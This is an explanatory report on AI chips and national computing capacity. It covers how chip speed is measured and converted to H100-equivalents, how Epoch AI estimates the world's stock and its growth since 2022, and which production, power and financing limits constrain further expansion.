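# The growth of AI computing hardware and what it means for national computing capacity

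## AI chips and the units in which computing capacity is measured

AI computing capacity is the amount of calculation that chips built for artificial intelligence can do in a given time. Companies need it to build and run AI models. *AI chips*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Governments treat the chips as strategic goods, and the US has restricted exports of advanced ones to China since October 2022.

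Measuring a country's AI computing power means combining the capacity of millions of chips of different makes and ages. Counting the chips would be misleading, because one Nvidia B300 has about five times the rated speed of one Huawei Ascend 950. Analysts therefore convert every chip into a common unit, and the choice of unit affects how large one country's lead over another appears.

### What an AI chip does

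An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does many copies of the same simple arithmetic at once. An ordinary processor (the CPU that runs a laptop) is good at long sequences of varied instructions, but the work of an AI model is more repetitive. Inside a model, text or images become lists of numbers, and the chip multiplies those lists by large tables of numbers called weights, which developers set when they build the model. This operation is called matrix multiplication. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications and almost as many additions. No entry in the result depends on any other, so thousands of small arithmetic units can work at the same time.

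Specialising chips for AI brings large gains. According to Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, the first version of Google's AI chip, the TPU, ran neural networks 29 times as fast as a CPU and with 80 times the energy efficiency. Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend are also AI chips. When it was unclear whether a chip counted as one, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, checked whether it supported number formats common in AI, whether it had fast memory and units dedicated to matrix multiplication, and whether anyone had trained a notable model on it.

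### Speed and precision

Chipmakers rate their chips in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. An operation is one multiplication or addition of two decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

The bits are the 0s and 1s that represent each number. More bits make the number more precise but, according to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, also require more storage and computation. Developers have found that AI models work well with less precise numbers, and formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. As a rule of thumb, halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). This holds only if the chip has circuits for the smaller format. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the Ironwood chip at 2,307 trillion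 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 4,614 trillion at 8 bits, but lists two earlier TPUs at the same speed for both formats.

A speed without a stated precision is therefore hard to interpret. Traditional supercomputers, which run scientific work such as simulations, are rated in 64-bit arithmetic. DatacenterDynamics points out that a machine that reaches 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion FLOP/s) in that format is more powerful than one that reaches 100 petaflops at 8 bits. Chipmakers also advertise "sparse" speeds, which count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Pilz and colleagues use only the lower, "dense" ratings, as does Epoch AI.

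### Training, inference and the supply of data

Developers train a model by passing data through it and adjusting its weights, often for weeks. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Training and inference place different demands on a chip because its arithmetic units are useful only while data reaches them fast enough.

Memory capacity determines how much of a model fits on one chip, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. In training, each weight fetched from memory is used in many calculations, so processing speed is usually the limit. Inference on a language model has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole request at once, which again requires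 a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to read the weights again for each token.

During decode for a single user, an H100's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. The chip is rated to read 3.35 trillion bytes and perform 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 590 operations for every byte. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, but producing a token requires only about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Operators reduce the idle time by serving many requests together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them.

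The inference speed of a machine running a single model depends on how many requests it handles at once. Handling more requests raises total output, but each user waits longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking body. With five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or about 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, the total rose to almost 49,000 tokens per second, but each user got only 32.

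Chips must also exchange data, since the largest models do not fit on one chip. In Nvidia's GB300 rack, which joins 72 chips of the B300 generation, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Traffic that leaves the rack travels at 100 gigabytes per second per chip, according to Epoch AI.

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves on real work. Waiting for memory or for other chips lowers it. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite tests by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in which H100s reached 700 to 750 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, a little under three-quarters of the rating. Those tests ran only matrix multiplication. Complete training runs achieve lower utilisation, so Epoch AI applies a utilisation rate when it estimates how much computation went into a model.

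### From a mixed fleet to one number

The most common unit for a mixed stock of chips is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, the computing power of one H100. The conversion takes the number of chips of each type, multiplies it by that type's rated speed at a stated precision, divides by the H100's speed at the same precision, and adds up the results:

H100e = sum over chip types of (number of chips × rated speed ÷ H100's rated speed)

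Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit speeds, so the divisor is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. An example fleet might have 100,000 each of Nvidia's B300, Google's Ironwood and Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Blablová and Rahman list the B300 at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, which implies about 5,000 trillion at 8 bits. Ironwood's speed is 4,614 trillion, and Epoch AI lists the Ascend 950DT at 1,000 trillion.

| Chip (100,000 of each) | 8-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | H100e per chip | H100e in total | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Bandwidth relative to an H100 |
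|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 5,000 | 2.53 | 253,000 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 | 2.33 | 233,000 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 0.51 | 51,000 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The 300,000 chips come to about 536,000 H100e. The Huawei chips are a third of the fleet by number but supply 9% of its rated speed.

The B300-equivalent, or B300e, works the same way but uses a newer chip as the reference. Dividing the fleet's total capacity by 5,000 instead of 1,979 gives about 212,000 B300e, so one B300e is worth roughly 2.5 H100e. One argument for the newer unit is that the H100 is losing market share. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth.

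The rule works poorly for some chips. Huawei's 910C, its best chip of 2025, has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits instead. That gives 752 divided by 989, or 0.76 H100e, which is 1.5 times the figure for the newer Ascend 950DT. Part of the difference may well be real, because the 910C contains more silicon. But an analyst who assumed the 910C runs 8-bit work only at its 16-bit speed would rate it at 0.38 H100e. Totals in H100e are comparable only if the analysts who calculated them treated such chips the same way.

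### How far rated speed can mislead

If one country owned 100,000 B300s and another owned 100,000 Ascend 950DTs, the first would have five times the processing speed of the second at 8 bits. The ratio would be 6.75 at 4 bits, based on Epoch AI's figures of 13,500 trillion FLOP/s for the B300 and 2,000 trillion for the Ascend. The first country would have only twice the memory bandwidth. The second would therefore need another 100,000 Ascends to match the first's bandwidth, but another 400,000 to match its 8-bit speed.

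Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same computing silicon but different memory bandwidth. The 950PR, which Huawei intends for prefill, has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, and the 950DT has 4, yet both count for the same number of H100e. For such reasons, Epoch AI also tracks the total memory bandwidth that makers have shipped. The choice of measure also affects national comparisons. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei were limited to Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's by processing speed and 3.2% by bandwidth.

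Epoch AI considers its H100e conversions most accurate for training, where processing speed is typically the bottleneck, so bandwidth is not necessarily the fairer measure. For inference, processing speed and bandwidth may each be inadequate alone. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. Nexithon Technologies reports the main result, which is that a GB300 provides about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Some of this difference comes from the links between chips, since the same generation of Nvidia silicon has about 1.9 times the capacity per chip in groups of 72 as in groups of eight.

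These figures come from a model of the hardware, but benchmark results point the same way. In one reported by Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, each GB300 chip sustained 57.5 AI agents at once, while each H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, sustained 1.4. The results are Nvidia's own, and the company has good reason to choose conditions that favor its latest product, but that alone can't explain a factor of 40. Recent chips linked in large groups probably provide more inference capacity than their H100e total suggests. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

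Software can matter as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis measurement in which one GB300 rack, serving each user about 35 tokens per second, produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Nvidia has refined its programming tools, CUDA, for more than fifteen years. Developers often describe Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as unstable and poorly documented. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

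It is uncertain how much of their rated performance Huawei chips deliver in use. Blablová and Rahman estimate that the 910C achieves about 593 trillion FLOP/s, some 80% of its rated speed, which would be a higher share than the H100 achieves. They calculated this by taking 60% of the H100's rated speed, because DeepSeek found that the 910C reached 60% of an H100's performance. If DeepSeek was comparing measured speeds, the estimate would fall to 420 to 450 trillion FLOP/s, less than 60% of the 910C's rated speed. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chips' performance in use is likely lower than the H100e figures imply.

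Reliability problems further reduce usable computing capacity, and no specification sheet accounts for them. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that interruptions during large training runs can be extremely costly, and that a model developed for one chip may run poorly on another. A country that owns several kinds of accelerator may therefore be unable to use them all for the same job.

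### Gigawatts

Analysts and companies also describe computing capacity by the electricity it needs, in gigawatts (billions of watts). A recent AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. Outsiders can often estimate a data centre's power capacity even if the company keeps its chip purchases secret, because a large site needs permits and cooling equipment. Epoch AI uses permits and satellite images to track such sites and their power capacity.

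The weakness of measuring capacity in watts is that newer chips do more computing per watt. At the power and 16-bit speed that Blablová and Rahman list, a gigawatt could supply 2.5 million of Nvidia's A100s, which date from 2020 and would together equal about 0.8 million H100e. The same gigawatt could supply 1.4 million H100s, or 830,000 B300s, equal to 2.1 million H100e. A gigawatt of Huawei's 910Cs would equal about 1.1 million H100e, roughly half the rated speed of a gigawatt of B300s. Google does not state the power draw of its Ironwood chip, but xpu.pub, a website on processors, infers about 1 kilowatt, which would put Ironwood slightly ahead of the B300 in speed per watt.

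Pilz and colleagues found that computing performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year across the leading AI supercomputers. OpenAI's gains in computing per watt closely match that rate. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew around fourfold each year. Measuring its growth in gigawatts alone would have understated the annual growth factor by about a quarter.

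The gap between gains in rated speed and gains in output is even wider for inference. The B300 has about 1.5 times the rated speed per watt of the H200, but it supported about 24 times as many agents per megawatt in the benchmark that Wccftech reported. Nvidia's claims for the GB300 rack range from "up to" 15 times to "up to" 80 times the H200's output per megawatt, depending on which model the chips run.

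Figures in gigawatts can also differ in what they include. Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025 and required about 300 megawatts, or 1,500 watts per chip. An H100 itself draws 700 watts; servers, networking and cooling take much of the rest. At that rate a gigawatt supports about 670,000 H100e. In January 2026 The Decoder reported a world total of over 15 million H100e needing over 10 gigawatts, or around 1.5 million per gigawatt. Newer chips explain some of the gap, but the world figure probably covers only the chips' own consumption. A government that planned its power supply from the second ratio could end up with half the electricity it needed.

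## How the world's stock of AI chips is estimated and how fast it has grown

No public register of AI chips exists, so the world's stock has to be estimated. The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI, which works mostly from company accounts. It splits a chipmaker's AI chip revenue by model, divides each model's revenue by that model's price, and converts the resulting chip counts to H100e. Every step involves some guesswork, more for some chipmakers than for others.

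### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips, and its sales are the easiest to estimate because it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's revenue from data centre computing, which excludes gaming chips and networking equipment. This revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. A small part of it comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI treats 95% to 99% as hardware sales.

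Epoch AI then works out which chips the revenue came from. Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by model, but it gives partial figures with its results. It put sales of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, at $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and at nearly 70% of computing revenue in the next quarter.

Prices are harder to establish because they depend on the size of the order and whether the chip comes inside a complete server. Epoch AI uses reports from journalists and analysts to set a range, such as $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 in 2023. The price chosen substantially changes the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), which would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000.

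Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025. At its assumed price of $43,000 each, they would have brought Nvidia $23.3 billion. Each B300 counts as 2.53 H100e, so these chips added about 1.37 million H100e to the world's stock, with a 90% range of 1.16 million to 1.61 million.

The results can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China. Huang was counting each of the two large pieces of silicon (dies) in a Blackwell chip, so his second figure means 3 million chips by the usual count. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. If Huang's round numbers are exact, the model undercounts by about 0.9 million H100e, or roughly 5% of what all makers had sold by then.

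### In-house chips and Huawei

Google designs its own TPUs and long kept them for its own data centres, though outside customers such as Anthropic were due to start buying them in 2026. Google pays the chip company Broadcom to produce TPUs, including those it keeps, so its spending on them can be estimated from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for 2024 and has said that 65% to 70% of such revenue comes from custom AI chips. Subtracting about $1 billion for Meta, the other main customer, leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google.

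To convert this spending into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of making the chip, including the silicon, memory and packaging. Its central estimate for the Ironwood TPU is $12,000, which is what a chip that costs $4,800 to make would sell for at a 60% profit margin. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would imply 50% more chips for the same money.

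Google also does not say how many chips of each generation it buys. In January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI concluded that production switches to new generations faster than it had assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), this revision and a few smaller ones raised its estimates of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their computing capacity by 36%.

Amazon does not separately report quarterly revenue from its Trainium chips. Epoch AI first estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from two data centres, in Indiana and Mississippi, that Amazon built for Anthropic. Satellite images and company statements suggested that these held about 1 million of the chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI then guessed how many more Amazon had elsewhere, which brought its total to 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon said it had just over 1.4 million. The estimate for the two sites may have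 been about right, and most of the error may have come from the guess about the rest. The correction lowered the world total by about 0.7 million H100e.

Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates for Huawei, which differ widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025 and the research firm Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, possibly counting only chips made entirely in China. In Epoch AI's data, Huawei's chips for that year come to about 0.53 million H100e, or 4% of the computing capacity added worldwide. The disagreement therefore hardly affects the world total, but it changes estimates of China's own production by a factor of four.

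In most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end. Growth rates are more reliable than totals, because an error of the same proportion every year doesn't affect them. If Epoch AI's price estimates were 20% too high every year, it would undercount the chips by the same proportion every year and still find the right growth rate.

### Counting data centres instead

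The alternative is to list the world's AI data centres and add up their chips. Pilz and colleagues did this for 2019 to 2025, using company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of which machines had trained notable models. They found about 500 systems, which covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. To work out that share, they needed estimates of chip production and sales from the revenue method or something like it.

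Public reporting on data centres is patchy. Google, for example, publishes little about where it installs its TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held around 71% of world capacity at the end of 2025, so most of it can go uncounted if a few firms don't disclose their systems. Pilz and colleagues also left out any system with less than 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. Their coverage of the largest systems was much better, and included about half of those used for the 25 largest training runs.

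Secrecy also differs between countries. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) compared countries using data on known clusters but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. A country's share in such data therefore depends partly on how openly its companies report.

Tracking individual sites works best for the largest, which are difficult to hide. Since August 2024 the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. That is growth of about 3.3× a year, compared with the 2.5× that Pilz and colleagues found for leading systems between 2019 and 2025. Colossus held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100 equivalents. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, took the record in June 2025 with 300,000, and Meta's Prometheus held it in May 2026 with 760,000.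 By November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI had projected 1.1 million H100 equivalents for it that July.

The sites now planned would not keep up this pace. The largest on Epoch AI's list for the start of 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6.5 million after another 18 months. Companies may still announce bigger sites or speed up existing ones. Even a record-holding site contains only a small share of the world's chips. New Carlisle had 470,000 H100e in December 2025, about 2.4% of all the capacity chipmakers had sold.

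### Growth since 2022

The first total from Epoch AI's sales data was more than 15 million H100e, published in January 2026 in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total at about 20 million. The estimates differ mainly because the January data relied on Nvidia and Broadcom accounts that ended around October 2025, while the May figure covers sales to the end of that year.

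In the table below, the rows for 2022 to 2024 are sums of the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's January data. The last row uses the figures from May.

| Year | Added, million H100e | Total at year-end, million H100e | Growth of additions | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.28 | – | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.6× | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.1× | 4.4× |
| 2025 | 13 to 14 | about 20 | 2.5× to 2.7× | 2.9× |

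The early growth rates are somewhat too high because the series starts from zero in 2022, leaving out many older chips that were still running, and includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. For Nvidia and Google alone, additions grew about 3.1× in 2024.

Published growth rates measure different things. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3× a year since 2019. It later found growth of 3.3× a year since 2022 across all major chipmakers, with a 90% range of 2.7× to 4.1×. Epoch AI describes the later figure as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, which are additions to that capacity.

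In a newer analysis from October 2026, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew roughly 6× in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The 2.5× rate is the better guide to the near future, because the 3.3× figure averages the one-time surge with the slower growth that followed. Over three years, sales would grow 36-fold at 3.3× a year and 16-fold at 2.5×.

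Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had booked no revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

### More chips and faster chips

Computing capacity grows when makers ship more chips and when each chip gets faster. Epoch AI's January data on Nvidia's third-quarter shipments show that the two contribute unevenly.

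| Third quarter of | Nvidia chips shipped | Capacity, H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 0.86 |
| 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 0.78 |
| 2025 | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.30 |

Between 2023 and 2024, all the growth came from selling more chips. The average chip became slightly slower because Nvidia was selling large numbers of the H20, a weakened model for China that counts as only 0.15 H100e. A year later, Nvidia shipped slightly fewer chips but almost three times the computing capacity, since Blackwell had largely replaced Hopper and H20 sales had almost stopped. A buyer who could get only H100s would have needed nearly three times as many chips as the year before to match that growth.

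Over the three years as a whole, the number of chips grew about 1.7× a year and the speed per chip about 1.9×. Pilz and colleagues found a similar split for the leading supercomputers, where the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6× a year.

The split also depends on what counts as one chip. Part of Blackwell's advantage comes from its second die, so some of the growth in "speed per chip" is growth in the amount of silicon. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, measured production by silicon area and expected more silicon to contribute more to growth (1.65× a year) than better silicon (1.35×).

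### Why the stock and the additions grow at different rates

The stock at the end of a year is the stock at the start plus the year's additions, minus any chips retired. Leaving retirements aside, the stock grows by this factor:

growth of stock = 1 + (additions during the year ÷ stock at the start)

The world had about 7 million H100e at the start of 2025 and added about 14 million that year, tripling the stock to 21 million. If additions then grow 2.5× a year, 35 million more in 2026 would bring the stock to 56 million, a 2.7× increase. Another 87.5 million in 2027 would bring it to 143.5 million, an increase of 2.6×. The stock's growth rate would gradually approach the 2.5× growth rate of additions.

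For the same reason, a slowdown in sales takes time to show in the stock. If makers sold 14 million H100e again in the second year, the stock would still rise by two-thirds, to 35 million.

A country's share of world capacity therefore depends heavily on what it has bought recently. If a country owned a tenth of the 21 million H100e and could buy no more, its share would fall below 4% a year later, when the world total reached 56 million.

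### The AI 2027 forecast and the total in late 2026

Dean's *Compute Forecast* is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of how AI could develop over the following years, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The forecast predicts that the world's stock of AI chips will reach 100 million H100e by December 2027, ten times Dean's figure for March 2025. Dean defines an H100e by a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it works with. For most chips, this gives about the same result as Epoch AI's 8-bit comparison, so the two sets of figures are comparable.

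Dean's forecast has been too low so far. Dean expected makers to add 11 million H100e in 2025 and the stock to reach 18 million by the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that they added 13 to 14 million and that the stock reached about 20 million. The forecast underestimated growth by more than these totals suggest, because Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 6.9 million. Dean's figures imply growth of 2.1× in 2025, while Epoch AI's imply 2.9×.

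Dean predicted that the world would have 40 million H100e by the end of 2026, and it had probably reached about that number by the end of September. Makers had sold 16 million H100e by September 2025 and sold roughly 4 million more in the last quarter of that year. If quarterly sales have doubled every nine months since then, makers sold another 19 million in the first three quarters of 2026, for a total of 39 million. Epoch AI also reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6× in a year, and multiplying the 16 million by 2.6 gives about 42 million. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs are consistent with this growth, having doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

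Extending the quarterly calculation to December gives a stock of about 49 million, and the round-number illustration above gives 56 million. Epoch AI suggested in May that the stock would again grow about 3× in 2026, to 60 million. If the stock ends the year between 49 and 60 million, makers could reach Dean's 100 million in 2027 by selling 1 to 1.7 times as much as in 2026. If additions keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock would pass 100 million between the summer and October of 2027.

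The forecast therefore looks likely to come true and may even be cautious. Its boldest prediction is for 2027, when Dean expects chipmakers to add 60 million H100e, but limits on chip production, electricity and money could slow them down. Even if the prediction is correct, it would be little evidence for the rest of AI 2027, because Dean considers the estimates of chip production and distribution relatively independent of the scenario. The later parts of the forecast, on how companies use their chips, assume the scenario's rapid progress in AI.

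### Chips that the totals miss or should leave out

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total. It assumes that a chip probably lasts three to six years, so some from 2022 and 2023 may already be out of service. Scrapping every chip in its data from those two years, about 1.6 million H100e, would have lowered the total at the end of 2025 by only 8%.

Other omissions make the total too low. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's gaming chips, which some AI developers use. As of February 2026 it also left out Amazon's newest chip, Trainium3, for lack of evidence. The bank Morgan Stanley had forecast production of about 180,000 of them in 2025, far fewer than the 1.4 million Trainium2s.

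The largest correction is for chips that makers have sold but data centres are not yet running. Nvidia may book a sale when a chip goes to a server maker, before the final customer receives it. Installation then adds to the delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months, though by the end of that year this had fallen to weeks. About 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would have been running if the overall delay were one quarter, and 12 million if it were two. This delay matters more than usual when sales grow this fast, because a large part of the stock is always new.

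Sales figures also don't show whether installed chips are being used. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 as AI companies competed for capacity, which suggests that few working chips were idle at that time.

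## What limits further growth: chip production, electricity and money

Sales of computing capacity can keep growing about 2.5× a year only if chip factories, memory makers, power companies and lenders all expand together, because a finished chip is useless without a powered building. The scarcest item in late 2026 is probably high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside each chip. Electricity and money are likely to become harder limits by about 2028.

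### Wafers and the machines that print them

Lithography machines project chip patterns onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), ASML plans to raise its capacity to build them by 30% in 2027. It had considered another 30% increase for 2028 but now wants a larger one, because it expects to fall short of demand in both years. Some customers have already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

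TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, whichever company designed them. It expects its sales to grow 44% in 2026 but has not raised its investment budget (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The budget is a record $60 billion to $64 billion, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, including an extra plant for the 3-nanometre process that most of the next AI chips will use. That plant will not produce in volume until the first half of 2028. A second plant in Arizona is due to start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. Money that TSMC spends now will therefore add little to the supply of wafers in 2027.

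AI companies can still get more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2025. Epoch expects wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years, as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to the 3-nanometre process.

### Packaging and memory

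The same four companies used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging in 2025, so they can get little more by outbidding other buyers. For their supply to grow much further, suppliers have to build new capacity.

Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the two sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck of late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. According to techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, the research firm TrendForce expects capacity to reach 120,000–140,000 by the end of 2026 and the shortfall to narrow over the year from about 20% of demand to 10%.

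Chips stayed hard to get because memory had become the scarcer part. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US make almost all high-bandwidth memory, and all three have effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines.

Demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has grown faster than the number of chips. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the H200. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. US export controls freed some supply for the designers by cutting off Chinese buyers. Samsung alone had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to China in December 2024. The freed supply was a one-time gain, and by the second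 half of 2025 the American companies were using nearly the whole supply.

### Servers, buildings and the grid

Manufacturers next assemble the chips into servers and racks. Public figures on this step are scarce, and Epoch AI's component data leave out racks and networking equipment. Assembly can be difficult. Focus Taiwan reported in October that Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer Hon Hai were using robots to improve the success rate for GB300 systems. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists only wafers, packaging and HBM as the main bottlenecks in chip production.

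A data centre takes longer to build than a chip. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that a large project in the United States takes about 24 months from approval to its first running chips, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These are judgements based on a few comparable projects in each country, and the American figure has the best data. US sites in Epoch AI's database took an average of 13 months if they generated their own power and 25 if they relied on the grid. The paper raises these figures to 18 and 30 months because the database may over-represent unusually fast projects and because queues have lengthened.

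Most of the delay comes from the grid. In 2023 a new power source in the US waited five years on average for a connection, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers, which change the voltage of the current, take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. The country also built an average of 700 miles of transmission lines a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 between 2012 and 2016.

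Many developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. xAI's Colossus uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. On-site power can save a year or more, but it usually costs more than grid electricity and is hard to scale to several gigawatts. Large turbines also take two to three years or longer to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028.

Better rules could free up capacity sooner than new equipment could add it. Texas connects new power plants in two to three years, compared with five to seven in much of the US, because it lets them start before all the surrounding grid upgrades are complete. Grids are also built for a few hours of peak demand, so they have spare capacity most of the time. According to the International Energy Agency, the US and EU could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if those data centres could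 reduce their consumption 1% of the time.

Local opposition could offset some of these gains. Residents worry about electricity prices, pollution and automation, and polls show that data centres are unpopular. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, and officials in many cities and counties, have proposed blocking new ones. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the broadest of these efforts will probably fail. Still, American projects have been fast partly because developers could choose the friendliest states, which used to include Georgia and Oklahoma.

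### Why delay costs more than dear electricity

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who argue for a coalition of democracies to build AI infrastructure, built a financial model to find out what matters most to a company choosing a data centre site. They modelled a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia GB200 chips in each of ten countries. The inputs include equipment, construction, electricity, staff, taxes, construction time, revenue over twelve years and a resale value at the end. They assume that an hour on one GB200 initially sells for $10, that customers use 70% of the available hours, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. They discount future income by about 6% a year.

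On these assumptions an American site is worth about $10 billion. Their paper lists how much of that value the owner would lose under various changes:

| Change | Loss of value, $ million |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | 877 |
| Opening one year late | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Opening six months late | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Electricity price rises 50% | 221 |
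| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it | 172 |

At full capacity, the site earns nearly $200 million a month. At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, 100 megawatts of electricity costs about $61 million a year, so one month's revenue would cover more than three years of electricity.

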